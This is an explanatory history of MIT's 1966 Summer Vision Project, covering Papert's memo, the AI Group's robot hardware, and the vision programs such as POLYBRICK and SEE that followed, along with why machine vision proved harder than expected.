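# The MIT Summer Vision Project of 1966 and the underestimated difficulty of machine vision

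## MIT's robot project before the summer of 1966

The Summer Vision Project was a plan to have summer workers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) build a large part of a computer vision system, a set of programs that identify the objects in a camera's picture. Seymour Papert, one of the two leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) research at MIT, set out the plan in a short memo of July 7, 1966. People now retell it as the summer when MIT expected students to solve computer vision, and that version has become the standard example of early AI researchers underestimating how hard machine vision is.

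In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) asked the summer workers for "a significant part of a visual system". He and his colleagues had by then spent most of a year building a robot that needed vision. How naive the plan was depends partly on what the robot could already do and on how hard its builders thought the remaining work would be.

### The AI Group and its goal

Papert ran the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Group with Marvin Minsky. *A Marriage of Convenience*, by Chiou, Music and colleagues, traces the group to 1959, when it consisted of a few research students, systems engineers and interested faculty. In 1963 it joined Project MAC, a new programme for computer research from across MIT. The group received about a third of the money that Project MAC got from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded research for the US Department of Defense. Minsky later told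 the Academy of Achievement in an interview that a former teacher of his, by then in Washington, had simply decided to give him a million dollars a year.

In *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition*, a 1983 preface to the group's collected memos, Minsky called these years "a golden age of financial support", in which the group followed for a decade whatever scientific direction it thought best. He also warned that "my memory is as treacherous as anyone's", so the details deserve some caution. If the general picture is right, the group chose its own problems, including vision. Papert had arrived after five years in Geneva with the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, and he and Minsky ran the group together so easily that either could leave the decisions to the other. The group stayed inside Project MAC until 1970, when it became the separate AI Laboratory, according to the Computer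 History Wiki's *Project MAC* entry.

AI Memos were informal, numbered papers in which members of the group recorded ideas for others to use before those ideas were ready for publication. Minsky described the typical memo as "little more than half-baked schemes". Papert's plan is number 100 in the series.

Minsky described the robot in Project MAC's progress report for July 1965 to July 1966. He seems to have written the description in the spring or early summer, since he looked back on work up to April and treated the summer as still to come. The goal was a computer-controlled machine that would take a fairly simple command and then, without human help, find the parts of a simple mechanical device, pick them up and put them together. A user might ask it to take apart an object on a table, or to build an object from a drawing. The command would name the result, and the machine would have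 to plan the movements itself. It would need vision to identify and locate each part before picking it up.

### The computer, the cameras and the arm

The machine's computer was a PDP-6, made by the Digital Equipment Corporation. The American Machine and Foundry Company had given the group the machine's industrial arm, which was hydraulically powered and electrically controlled. Its hand could do little more than grip, but Minsky thought this sufficient for "our present simple goals". A second arm, almost complete, had jointed sections with hydraulic "biceps" and looked more like a lobster's limb than a person's. The group also had a touch sensor that measured the position and pressure of a contact.

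The group had two cameras. TVA was a vidicon, an ordinary kind of television camera. TVB, which was more precise, was an image dissector that the group called the vidisector. A program could direct the vidisector to any point in the scene and get back a measurement of the light there, so it could examine one corner of a box and skip the empty table. According to Maguire and Arnold (1967), in *Intelligent robots*, Minsky's image dissector collected light from the chosen point until the light had produced a fixed level of electric current, and the computer then calculated the brightness from the time this had taken. Dark points therefore took longer to measure, though Minsky told Maguire and Arnold that a new model would not "spend a lot of time looking at a hole".

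Maguire and Arnold put the dissector's field at 1,000 by 1,000 points, or a million in all. That was an awkward amount of data for a PDP-6, though it would make only a small photograph today. The group's machine had a core memory of only 16,000 words in early 1966, according to Peter Samson, who explained in Project MAC's report that work on a music program had stopped for lack of room. A word is the unit in which a computer stores and fetches numbers. If each word held one brightness reading and no space was set aside for a program, the memory could hold a patch of about 126 by 126 points.

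Relief was supposed to come that summer, in the form of a very large and fast memory of 2<sup>18</sup> words, each of 40 bits. The arithmetic is still tight:

- 2<sup>18</sup> is 262,144, so a full picture at one reading per word would need almost four such memories.
- Four readings of ten bits each fit into a 40-bit word. Packed in this way the picture takes up 250,000 words, which leaves about 12,000 for all the programs that are to analyse it.
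- The memory needed 2.5 microseconds for each access. Fetching a million separate readings once takes 2.5 seconds, before any calculation, and most methods of analysis have to look at each point and its neighbours several times.

So a program on this machine could not store the whole picture in full detail before analyzing it. It had to sample coarsely, decide where to look again, and discard most of what it measured. The vidisector suited this kind of use. Minsky wanted a general-purpose computer for flexible research, even though it would be much slower, and expected that special hardware might take over some of the work once the group understood it better. The large memory also seems to have arrived late, or at least to have taken a long time to install, because Maguire and Arnold wrote in May 1967 that Minsky "is adding" a memory of that size.

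### What already worked

The group had completed two demonstrations with the whole apparatus. In "ball catching", the arm intercepted a thrown ball while the vidicon camera followed it. In "cube handling", the machine located a cube on a table by sight and touch and picked it up. Both look impressive for 1966, and they were serious tests of a robot because every device and program had to work at once.

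They were much less demanding as tests of vision. Minsky acknowledged in Project MAC's report that the ball was a small, moving object that stood out sharply from its surroundings, and that the program only had to track the bright (or dark) spot, not analyse its shape. He called the cube the next stage of complexity. But a program written for one cube on a table only has to find the cube's position, and the touch sensor was there to help. It does not have to identify the object or decide which of several visible surfaces belong together.

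Adolfo Guzman, a student in the group, had worked on the part that the demonstrations left out. His program POLYBRICK found boxes (strictly, parallelepipeds, solids with six flat faces in parallel pairs) in a scene with several objects, some of them partly hidden behind others. This partial hiding, called occlusion, is one of the central difficulties of vision because the outline that reaches the camera is no longer that of any single object. POLYBRICK could handle occlusion, as well as scenes that included objects other than boxes. For one sample drawing, it returned five lists of labels, one for each box it had found.

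POLYBRICK worked from a line drawing, never from a camera. *POLYBRICK* (Guzman, 1966) describes the data as "2-dimensional idealized projections". The program received the coordinates of every corner in the drawing and a table of which corners were joined by an edge. The drawing had no missing or false lines, and parallel edges stayed exactly parallel, which they do not in a photograph. In effect, the lines and corners had already been found, and the program had to interpret them. Some drawings were still ambiguous because a visible corner may belong to objects of several different shapes. Guzman admitted that the program called such corners boxes "somewhat arbitrarily".

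*Some Aspects of Pattern Recognition by Computer* (Guzman, 1967), a master's thesis that Guzman finished under Minsky's supervision in January of that year, shows how much difficulty the perfect input concealed. One chapter lists what goes wrong when a program tries to find regions in a real picture, a region being a connected patch whose colour, texture or other surface property is roughly constant. If two lamps shine on a flat face, the lines of equal brightness curve across it and look nothing like its edges. The program may split the side of a cylinder into two regions. Lettering on a box or the grain in wood produces many small regions that the program must recognise as unimportant and ignore, and shadows and camera noise add regions that correspond to no surface. Guzman suggested remedies for many of these problems, such as reading the same spot several times and averaging, which wastes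 time. But a program like POLYBRICK could not use any of the results until another program had dealt with these problems.

One earlier project at MIT had interpreted photographs as views of solid objects. Lawrence Roberts described it in his doctoral thesis, *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids* (Roberts, 1963), which he wrote under Peter Elias rather than Minsky. Later work on such scenes started from this thesis, and *How to See a Simple World* (Mackworth, 1975) explains in detail how it worked. Roberts wrote two separate programs. The first reduced a photograph to a line drawing. The second interpreted the drawing as a view of solid objects, each built from only three models (a cube, a wedge and a six-sided prism), which the program could stretch, turn, move and join together.

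The second program looked in the drawing for a distinctive fragment, such as a corner where three suitable polygons meet, and searched its models for a matching one. It then paired corners of the model with corners of the drawing. If R is the unknown transformation from the model to the actual object, and P is the known perspective transformation of the camera, then the combined transformation from model to picture is H = RP. Four pairs of corners are enough to calculate H. With more than four, the program found the H that fitted best and rejected the model if too much error remained. It then calculated R = HP<sup>−1</sup>, which determined the object apart from its distance from the camera. It found that distance by assuming that the object stood on the ground.

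Mackworth found weaknesses in both halves. Later research on line finding suggested that simple methods like Roberts's usually could not produce the complete drawing that the second program required. Mackworth also followed the published procedure by hand and found that it would fail on a drawing of a wedge sitting on a box, even if every line was right. These judgements came nine years after the summer of 1966. To someone planning a vision system at MIT that year, Roberts's thesis was more likely an encouragement, since it showed that a computer could go from a photograph to solids in space, at least for the simplified scenes of plain geometric solids that researchers came to call the blocks world.

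### Minsky's estimate of the difficulty

Minsky wrote in Project MAC's report that machine vision was difficult "in an engineering sense rather than a theoretical one", and "complex and intricate, rather than intellectually baffling". Many people had tried particular schemes for recognising patterns, and the schemes had failed. Minsky attributed this to each scheme being a single special-purpose technique, not to a lack of good techniques. He believed that seeing needed a large system with many techniques working together.

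This guess was reasonable. It was also convenient, because if the pieces exist and the trouble lies in putting them together, a group with money, a big computer and many programmers is in a good position to succeed. But nobody had yet built a system of the size he had in mind, so nobody could know whether the existing techniques would be good enough for it. Guzman's list of bad regions and false edges gives some reason to doubt that they would be.

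Minsky expected the work to be slow. He described August 1965 to April 1966 as a period of tool-building, after which the group could "begin serious study" of its hardest problem, the analysis of real three-dimensional scenes. He expected that problem to take up most of the group's attention "for an indefinite period", which suggests he did not think vision could be solved in a summer. Controlling the arm seemed easier to him because people understood it better. He called the existing programs for reading a scene "rudimentary". They could examine selected parts of a view, look for pieces of flat-sided objects and convert what they found into positions in the room.

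Yet in the same pages Minsky wrote that a "first-generation system for seeing" should be in operation "this fall". It would merge the camera programs with an extended version of Guzman's program. The system would divide a scene into regions, using colour and texture as well as edges, combine the regions into likely objects, and produce an abstract model of the objects in space.

Both statements can be sincere. A first version of something may run within a few months while the problem behind it stays open for years, and Minsky did not specify how well the fall system would have to see. The word "merging" looks optimistic, however. The camera programs were rudimentary by Minsky's own account, and Guzman's program needed a flawless drawing. To join them, either the camera programs had to produce something close to that drawing or Guzman's program had to work from flawed ones. Either would have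 been a large advance.

The next demonstration on Minsky's list was to build a specified structure from various objects piled on a table, using the camera to check the work. He noted that this would be the first demonstration to require "a truly complex visual system". Papert's memo followed in July, a few months before the merged system was due.

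## What Papert's memo proposed

Papert begins the memo with the problem of how "to use our summer workers effectively" at the AI Group. He chose vision partly because people could program parts of it separately, while the finished system would still be "complex enough to be a real landmark" in pattern recognition. Much of the memo is a list of ten program stages with names beside them. MIT's online catalogue dates the memo July 1 instead of July 7, and some later references repeat the earlier date.

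### Goals and timetable

Papert gave the project three general goals. The "primary goal", which he called figure-ground analysis, was to divide a picture from the vidisector camera into likely objects, likely background areas and "chaos". Chaos presumably meant whatever the programs could not sort into the other two categories. Including it was sensible because the programs then did not have to account for every part of the picture.

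The next goal was region description, or working out the shape and surface properties of each region. Papert thought this was inseparable in practice from figure-ground analysis, because a program needs a good deal of information about shapes and surfaces before it can distinguish an object from its background. The "final goal" was object identification, in which the system would name objects by matching them with "a vocabulary of known objects".

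The plan covers naming objects, but none of its ten stages calculates how far away an object is or where it stands on the table. Roberts's program had attempted this, and the robot's arm would need it. So Papert seems to have meant "a significant part of a visual system" literally.

Papert wanted a simple version running as soon as possible, which the group would then elaborate. His timetable had three steps:

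- **July:** balls, bricks and cylinders that do not overlap, each face with its own uniform colour or texture, on a plain background.
- **August, first priority:** the same sorts of object with complicated surfaces and backgrounds. His examples were a cigarette pack with writing and coloured bands, and a cylindrical battery.
- **August, after that:** "tools, cups, etc."

On the date of the memo, 24 days remained in July and 31 in August. Papert fixed the basic structure only for the first phase, which would end sometime in July, and he invited everyone to help discuss the second. The August items were therefore tentative.

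### Starting from surfaces

Papert described the system's planned use of surfaces "rather than lines or contours" as "an original feature". The earlier MIT programs, Guzman's POLYBRICK and Roberts's program, had both interpreted lines.

A line finder searches for abrupt changes in brightness and then has to link them into an outline. If two neighbouring surfaces are almost the same grey, the line between them may have a gap, and a later program that needs a complete outline may fail. A surface finder searches for areas that look alike throughout. It can combine many readings from one patch, so a single bad reading does less damage. It can use colour and texture as well as brightness, and the patch it finds always has a closed edge. But two surfaces that look alike, even along a short stretch of their border, can merge into one patch.

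Papert named no earlier systems, so "original" probably means original compared with the line-based work around him. His plan still used lines in the later stages, once the system had regions whose edges it could trace.

The work starts with what Papert called quality functions, which provide a choice of numbers for describing each place in the picture. The vidisector measures the intensity of light at a point through each of three colour filters. The programs use these three intensities to calculate further quantities, such as the ratio of one to another. They also calculate properties of a small neighbourhood, including its texture, sums over a patch and rates of change from one point to the next.

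The reason for taking ratios is easiest to see with an example. Suppose a cylinder stands on a table, with a lamp to its left and the camera slightly above it. (All the numbers here are invented, and so is the choice of red and green, since Papert did not specify the filters.)

| Part of the cylinder's side | Red reading | Green reading | Red ÷ green |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the light | 120 | 60 | 2 |
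| In shade | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| In the light, with a highlight that adds 50 to each reading | 170 | 110 | about 1.55 |

A program that used only the red readings would find 120 on one part of the side and 60 on another, and might well report two surfaces. The ratio of red to green is 2 in both places, so a program that used the ratio could treat them as one surface. If the light has strength L and the surface reflects fractions r and g of the red and green light, the readings are Lr and Lg. L cancels out when they are divided, leaving a ratio of r/g. This works as long as the light in the shade has the same colour as the light elsewhere.

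A highlight breaks the rule because it is partly a reflection of the lamp itself, which adds to both readings instead of multiplying them. The ratio becomes (Lr + h)/(Lg + h), where h is the added light, and drops from 2 to about 1.55. The program then splits the region, although the surface is the same all over. A program that ignored differences of that size would also merge surfaces that have different colours. Papert included a stage to detect highlights, but it comes several steps after the one that proposes the regions.

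Ratios can also hide an edge that the system needs. Suppose the first two rows of the table came from two faces of a plain brick, one facing the lamp and one turned away from it. The ratio is again 2 for both, so the program would merge faces that it should keep apart. Brightness would have separated them, so it is the better measure for the brick, although the ratio is better for the side of the cylinder.

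The next stage, quality distribution analysis, would select the available functions "appropriate to the given scene". Papert gave this stage a single line, though it looks like one of the harder ones, because the program has to choose its measurements before it has identified an object as a cylinder or a brick. He avoided most of this difficulty in his July scenes by giving each face a distinct colour or texture. But he also asked for bricks "with faces of the same or different colors or textures", which seems to bring the difficulty back. Perhaps he meant that two faces could share a colour if their textures differed.

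Preliminary region proposal then takes the selected functions and returns connected regions with "constant" surface properties. Papert rightly put the word in quotation marks, because no real reading is exactly constant. For the cylinder, this step should return three regions: the curved side, the flat top and the table.

Another program, the symbolic picture model, records which parts of the picture the system has investigated and which regions it has found. It calls the region program repeatedly "until satisfied", a condition Papert did not define. Working piece by piece suited a computer that could not hold a full picture in its memory.

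### From regions to a named cylinder

The system then starts a property list for each region, which records what the programs have found out about it. Papert wanted at least seven entries: surface quality, size, size of boundary, a list of boundary points, an "x-y rectangle", moments and a list of neighbouring regions. The x-y rectangle is presumably the upright rectangle that just encloses the region. The moments are sums over the region's points that give its centre and how it spreads out. The neighbours of the cylinder's side, for example, are the flat end and the table.

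Boundary construction takes the rectangle from this list, examines that part of the picture on a finer grid, and returns the points of the outer boundary in order. The list already had boundary points, but a program needs their order to distinguish a straight stretch from a bend. Papert left inner boundaries, the edges of holes, to later versions.

Two closely related stages then describe the outline. The curve-properties programs take a list of points and report whether the curve is convex, straight, part of an ellipse, or smooth (free of corners). Curve segmentation divides the outline into pieces and records how the pieces relate to each other. Here Papert gave his only worked example, the two visible faces of a cylinder:

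- **Face 1** is convex and smooth. This is the flat end, a circle that looks like an ellipse when the camera sees it at an angle.
- **Face 2** has four segments: a line, a smooth convex curve, another line and a smooth concave curve. The lines are the left and right edges of the curved side. The convex curve is the bottom rim, and the concave curve is where the flat end cuts into the outline. The two lines are parallel to each other, and so are the two curves.

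This description turns "cylinder" into something a program can check, but it depends on the view. Seen exactly from the side, the cylinder's end disappears and the outline is a rectangle, which could be the face of a brick. Even in a good view, Face 1 is ambiguous because a ball also produces a smooth, convex region. An elongated ellipse would rule out the ball, but the end of a cylinder seen head-on is a circle.

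Shading could help with that case, since a ball usually darkens gradually towards one side and an evenly lit flat end does not. Papert assigned shading to a stage for global surface properties, which describes the surface of a region as a whole. His elementary examples of these properties were shading, highlights and local changes in texture, and his advanced ones were surface shape and orientation. A system that had found its regions using colour ratios would have to go back to the original intensities for this stage, because the ratios remove the shading.

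Identification comes last, along with a "high level executive" that presumably controlled the other programs. Papert proposed a list of PATTERN-ACTION rules. The system compares the pattern with a region's property list, and the action may then change that list but usually leaves it unchanged. An action could be a simple logical rule or a program in CONVERT, which could call any other function of the system. Project MAC's report describes CONVERT as a language of paired patterns and "skeletons". The computer searches the pairs until a pattern fits the given expression, then puts the matching parts into the corresponding skeleton. Guzman had written POLYBRICK in CONVERT, so this part of the design relied on a language the group already used.

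A rule for the cylinder might look for a region that fits Face 2, check whether its concave curve borders a region that fits Face 1, and label the two together as a cylinder. This is a guess, because Papert said only that descriptions like the one above would serve as patterns. The rule would need more than a single property list, since a cylinder occupies two regions. The list of neighbours makes this possible, but Papert did not explain how the system would group several regions into one object. He also gave figure-ground analysis, the primary goal, no stage of its own. He probably expected the rules to handle both the grouping and the figure-ground analysis.

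People can add more of these rules without rewriting the rest, and Papert wrote that he wanted "maximal flexibility" in this respect. A new rule could also repair an earlier mistake, such as by rejoining a region that a highlight had split. But someone has to think of each rule first, and the memo has no estimate of how many the system would need.

### Which goals were modest

The scenes planned for July were deliberately simple. The objects did not overlap, so each outline would belong to a single object. Their faces were uniform, so each region would usually match one face, and only three kinds of object needed models. With good lighting, it was reasonable to hope for a system that could handle a few such scenes. This would still have been real progress at MIT, because the programs would have had to produce their own outlines from camera readings. Three and a half weeks was very little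 time for that, especially since a mistake in the early stages would spoil the input to the later ones.

The cigarette pack is a much larger extension than it looks, because its letters and bands are also regions, each with a boundary and a property list, and the system has to determine that they lie on one face of one box. Guzman later listed the same difficulty in his thesis. Starting from uniform surfaces makes the problem worse, because the design treats a change of colour as evidence of a new surface. A patterned background causes the same confusion outside the object's edge.

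Papert's phrase "tools, cups, etc." set no limit on how many kinds of object the group would have to model, and each kind needed a new model. Representing the hole in a cup's handle requires the inner boundaries that Papert had postponed. A hammer may have a wooden part and a metal part, and pliers change shape when they open. Papert also gave no test for success at any step, such as a number of scenes or an acceptable error rate, so nobody could have said exactly when the group had reached a goal.

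Papert's timetable leaves out some hard problems. He excluded overlapping objects in July and did not add them in August, even though POLYBRICK could handle them in drawings. He also did not mention the shadows that objects cast on the table or on each other. These omissions suggest that he did not plan to solve all of vision by September, but he expected quick progress, since he scheduled cups and tools for the end of the eight weeks.

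### Who was to do the work

People often say that MIT gave this job to undergraduates. Sweeney (2016) wrote in *50 years of computer vision*, a message to a university mailing list, that MIT had thought the task simple enough for undergraduates. The claim can be partly checked against Project MAC's printed list of its personnel up to July 1, 1966, six days before the memo's date.

| Person | Part of the system | Position in Project MAC's list |
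|---|---|---|
| Sussman | Region proposal, property lists, boundaries, identification; coordinator of meetings | Undergraduate |
| Guzman | Identification | Research assistant |
| Geffner | Curve properties and segmentation | Research assistant |
| Lamport | Symbolic picture model, property lists | Research staff |
| Henneman | Identification | Research staff |
| Gosper | Adviser on quality functions and boundaries | Research staff |
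| Greenblatt | Adviser on boundaries | Technical assistant (research staff in the AI Group's own list) |
| Speciner | Quality functions, global surface properties | Not listed |
| Simpson | Choice of quality functions, curve properties and segmentation | Not listed |
| Benjamin | Global surface properties | Not listed |
| White | Curve properties and segmentation | Not identified |

Gerald Sussman is the only one of the eleven listed as an undergraduate. The list gives people's positions at Project MAC, not their enrolment, so a member of staff could also have been a student somewhere. Sussman was 19 and had more to do than anyone else, so the popular version of the story has some truth in it. But he worked on identification with Guzman and William Henneman, and Henneman had already written a set of programs for analysing abstract machines. Leslie Lamport, in a later note on *Summer Vision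 Programs*, recalled programming in Lisp for the project that summer.

The four others are harder to place. Anyone who arrived for the summer in July would have come too late for the list, and some of them may well have been undergraduates. MIT's personnel list for July 1967 to July 1968 includes an M. Speciner in a category of instructors, research assistants "and Others". Sussman, who received his bachelor's degree in 1968, is in the same category, so the listing does not settle Speciner's status in 1966. OEIS's *User:Mike Speciner*, a profile on a mathematics website, mentions MIT degrees in mathematics and physics but gives no dates. Simpson and Benjamin do not appear on the later list either.

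White may be Jon L. White, who later became known for his work on Lisp. A "W. L. White" was on Project MAC's academic staff in 1966, but nothing connects that person with the vision project. According to *Guide to the Jon L. White collection on Common Lisp* (Doub, Hayden and Lott, 2017), Jon L. White had a bachelor's degree from Carnegie-Mellon and a master's from Harvard, and joined the AI Laboratory in 1969. That date looks too late, because the 1967–68 list has a J. L. White on the research staff, and a software archive attributes an unsigned AI Memo of April 1967, *PDP-6 LISP (LISP 1.6) Revised*, to White (1967). None of these sources shows that he was at MIT in July 1966 or gives the dates of his degrees. Judging by the positions in the lists, between one and five of the eleven were undergraduates.

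## What was built, and what remained unsolved

Members of the AI Group wrote up a series of vision programs between July and November 1966. The MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Bibliography* (1976) lists six AI Memos on them, several of which match stages of Papert's plan.

### The programs of summer and autumn 1966

Sussman and Guzman wrote *A Quick Look at Some of Our Programs* in July, and John White wrote *Additions to the Vision Library* in August. The bibliography gives only the titles, which is not enough to match the papers to a stage, but they suggest that the group had programs to describe within weeks of the plan. The bibliography also lists White as the author of several Lisp papers from 1967 and 1968, which makes it more likely that the White in Papert's memo was Jon L. White.

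White's next memo, *Figure Boundary Description Routines for the PDP-6 Vision Project* (1966), covers the middle of the plan, from constructing a boundary to dividing it into curves. It describes programs that turned the vidisector's output into mathematical descriptions of the boundaries around objects. The programs took a sequence of points along a boundary and found the straight line or piece of a conic (the family of curves that includes circles and ellipses) that fitted best. They produced a list of these lines and curves for each boundary.

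Fitting is necessary because a sloping edge on a grid of points looks like a staircase. For example, four neighbouring boundary points might be (0,0), (1,0), (2,1) and (3,1). The best-fitting line is usually defined as the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points, which here is y = 0.4x − 0.1. No point is more than 0.3 of a grid step from it. The line replaces the four points with two numbers, 0.4 and −0.1, and a straight edge of four hundred points could also be reduced to two numbers.

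A conic is the set of points where ax² + bxy + cy² + dx + ey + f = 0. Five numbers are enough to specify it, because multiplying all six coefficients by the same nonzero number leaves the curve unchanged. White's two kinds of piece, lines and conics, were enough for Papert's example of a cylinder, whose curved side is described by a line, a conic, a line and a conic, in that order. But because a conic has more adjustable numbers than a line, it can always fit a slightly uneven edge at least as well, so a program also needs a rule for when a straight line is good enough.

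Griffith's *POLYSEG* (1967) used only straight lines. The program took the points around a closed boundary and returned the corners of a polygon close to it. This suits a brick but turns the rim of a cylinder into a row of short sides.

Lamport's October memo, *Summer Vision Programs*, starts from a square array of numbers that describes a scene. Papert had made Lamport responsible for the record of which regions the system had found, so the programs were probably part of that work. Lamport later wrote that he did not remember the memo, though it appeared to describe his programs, and that it was "of no technical interest".

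The other two programs fit the plan less well. *Sides 21* (Greenblatt and Sordillo, 1966) described a program that turned a picture's brightness values into a graph of the lines forming the sides of a solid or flat figure. Papert had wanted to start from surfaces, so the group was evidently pursuing lines as well. Krakauer's *A Description of the CNTOUR Program* presented a tool that plotted the brightness of a vidisector image as a relief map with contour lines. People could use it to aim and focus the camera. The plot of a high-contrast image resembled a line drawing.

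The record does not show whether anyone ran the summer's programs together to name an object, such as a ball or a brick, in front of the camera. Some vision programs of the period did work. Minsky and Papert (1973), in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, named the tower-building programs of 1965–66 as a significant step. These programs used vision of real blocks that were well lit and did not hide one another. The proposal's short history goes from there to Guzman's later work on occlusion, without mentioning a system that had named cylinders and cigarette packs in 1966. Minsky and Papert were asking their sponsor for money and would have had good reason to mention one, so the omission is weak evidence that the summer's work did not get that far.

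### The robot in May 1967

Ten months after the memo, Minsky told Maguire and Arnold that the robot could so far only stack identical blocks. It distinguished the blocks from the background, located them and piled them into a tower. Minsky next wanted it to build a house with an arched roof from curved blocks of different sizes. To do that, it would have to work out whether a given block fitted a given place.

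The robot still worked from lines. It followed changes in brightness until it found an intersection, stored it, and searched for another line until it had assembled a shape. The group was only now programming a surface-based approach that began with a coarse scan for colour combinations, textures and simple statistics and then found boundaries. This sounds very much like the first half of Papert's plan. The group may have been rewriting the summer's programs, or it may never have connected them to the robot.

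Minsky had also turned against the part of Papert's plan in which the system would identify objects by matching regions with stored descriptions. He ruled out comparing an object with a known description or picture because this would be "disastrous" when one object hid part of another. Instead, he wanted the machine to form hypotheses from small clues, give each a level of confidence, and look again for evidence that confirmed or contradicted it.

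### How SEE separated objects

Guzman found a way to handle much of the occlusion problem, at least in drawings. His doctoral thesis, *Computer Recognition of Three-Dimensional Objects in a Visual Scene* (Guzman-Arenas, 1968), presented a program called SEE that divided a drawing of flat-sided solids into separate bodies without needing a model of each kind of solid. Project MAC's report for 1967–68 describes this as a change of approach, since the group's method a year earlier had required such models.

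SEE examined each vertex, a point where lines meet, for evidence about which of the surrounding faces belonged together. It recorded the evidence as links between faces. Three types of vertex did most of the work:

- At a fork, or Y-junction, three lines meet and every angle is less than 180 degrees. SEE linked each pair of the three faces.
- At an arrow, three lines meet and one angle is greater than 180 degrees. SEE linked the two faces on either side of the arrow's shaft.
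- At a T, one line stops against another. This usually happens where one body hides part of another, so SEE treated it as evidence against linking faces across the bar of the T. If the stopped line continued from a second T further along, SEE added two links between the parts on either side of the obstruction.

A drawing of a single cube with its top, left and right faces visible has nine lines and seven vertices. The middle vertex, where all three faces meet, is a fork. Three edges run from it to the outline, one between each pair of faces, and each ends in an arrow. The other three vertices are corners where two lines meet, and they produce no links.

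| Vertex | Top–left | Top–right | Left–right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central fork | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrow between top and left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrow between top and right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Arrow between left and right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total links | 2 | 2 | 2 |

SEE merges two groups of faces when at least two strong links join them. The top and left faces have two links, so they merge. The right face has two links to each of them, which makes four to the merged group, so it joins as well. SEE therefore reports one body with three faces.

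The requirement for two links protected SEE against coincidences. If a corner of one cube lines up by chance with an edge of another, it may produce a false link between them, but one false link is not enough to merge two bodies. However, a real body may also have too few links. If something hides the cube's central fork, the three arrows provide only one link between each pair of faces. SEE therefore also used weak links, for example where an arrow had nearly parallel lines beside it, and a later rule merged groups joined by one strong and one weak link.

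The method worked on complicated piles, though Guzman-Arenas also showed failures. SEE correctly separated one ambiguous arrangement of blocks, but when he added another block on the right, SEE missed one of the inner cubes. Once SEE had grouped the faces, the computer could still use an abstract model to identify one group as a triangular prism. This largely avoided Minsky's objection, because the program no longer needed the model to find the object.

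Like POLYBRICK, SEE started from a line drawing, not a camera picture. Guzman-Arenas outlined a way to turn a picture into a drawing. A program divided the picture into squares, ignored the uniform ones, split the others into four and repeated this until only lines and vertices remained. He described the next steps, removing shadows and looking for missing lines, as "still unfinished".

### From the camera to a drawing

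The group had thus worked on the later stage of vision first. In the *1968–1969 Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1969) wrote that they had discussed the interpretation of clean pictures the previous year and were now turning to getting such pictures from the real world. They called the history of edge-finding programs "long and inconclusive".

In one of their examples, Arnold Griffith measured the brightness of three dull white cubes against a dark background, at 1,000 points along each horizontal scan. Even in this simple scene, a highlight ran along the front edge of one cube, and the top of that cube reflected the bright cube above it despite its dull paint. One corner had a spot of dirt, and shadows added boundaries where no object had an edge.

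Griffith looked for edges with a second derivative, which measures how quickly the rate of change is itself changing. With separate readings, a program can subtract each reading from the next and then do the same with the results. These invented readings show why this helps:

| Part of the scan | Brightness readings | Second differences |
|---|---|---|
| Face that brightens evenly | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 | 0, 0, 0 |
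| Edge against a dark background | 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20 | 0, 10, −10, 0 |
| Thin highlight on an edge | 10, 10, 14, 10, 10 | 4, −8, 4 |

Taking second differences removes the even shading and makes the edges stand out, but it also amplifies the noise. If every reading has an independent random error of typical size s, a second difference has an error of √6 × s, or almost two and a half times as much. Averaging neighbouring points reduces the error but blurs thin features, and a coarse scan may miss a highlight. The internal edges of a cube, between two faces of the same paint, often gave only small signals, and SEE needed those edges for its forks and arrows.

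Berthold Horn, another member of the group, put the noise at about 1 per cent of the signal in *The Binford-Horn LINEFINDER* (1971). He saw little point in a better camera, because the surfaces of clean, evenly painted blocks varied by about as much. Shading was often a bigger problem, because blocks reflect light onto each other. Brightness often varied more within one face than between two neighbouring faces.

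According to Horn, programs had been able to draw a single convex solid for several years, and people expected the extension to several solids to be easy, but it had become reliable "only recently". The first part of the new program, by Thomas Binford, scanned about a million points in a few minutes and kept those that seemed to continue an edge. Horn's part fitted lines to these points and joined the lines into vertices. The drawings of simple scenes were excellent. In complicated scenes, the program missed lines between faces of similar brightness, and the missing lines could vary between attempts. Sometimes it joined unrelated vertices, and the drawing could become impossible to interpret.

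Horn thought that a program could reliably detect only features that extended over some distance, because these let it collect evidence from many points. A vertex is too small for this, so the program had to infer it from lines that seemed to meet. SEE took most of its evidence from vertices, a part of the drawing that the camera programs had to guess.

Texture caused a different difficulty. Minsky and Papert's report for 1968–69 includes an example of a cube that camouflage made hard to see in a photograph. Horn found it by measuring distance instead of looking for its outline. His program moved the lens until the fine detail around a point was strongest relative to the coarse detail, and that setting gave the distance. A row of these measurements traced the cube's profile. But the method needs surface detail to focus on, so it is of little use on the plain painted blocks that were easiest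 for the line finders.

### Joining the parts

By early 1970 the group had a chain of programs that went from a picture to named objects. Binford's TOPOLOGIST found regions of similar points and traced their boundaries, much as Papert had planned in 1966. SETUP, by Hosakere Mahabala, turned the resulting lines into a consistent drawing for SEE. Patrick Winston's program then recognised wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks, and learned to identify arrangements such as towers and bridges. This seems to be the earliest clear record of the AI Group covering all these steps, more than three years after Papert's memo, and the programs handled only flat-sided solids.

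Minsky and Papert nevertheless thought a fixed sequence of stages was the wrong design, because each stage passed its mistakes to the next. If each of the ten stages in Papert's plan were right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, all ten would be right only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). If the line finder missed an inner edge, SEE might report one object instead of two, or two instead of one. The information needed to correct the mistake was often available only at a later stage.

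They addressed this by having the later stages direct the earlier ones to recheck specific places in the picture. A missing line often started at an inward corner of a drawing, for example, so a program could propose a few lines there and check each against the picture. A test that wrongly accepts one empty place in a hundred will produce about 100 false lines if a program applies it to 10,000 places, but fewer than one if it checks only 30 likely places. Griffith already had a complete working system of this kind. Richard Orban's ERASER similarly used vertex types and the brightness of regions to remove shadows from a drawing before SEE received it, though it left some shadows to avoid deleting real edges.

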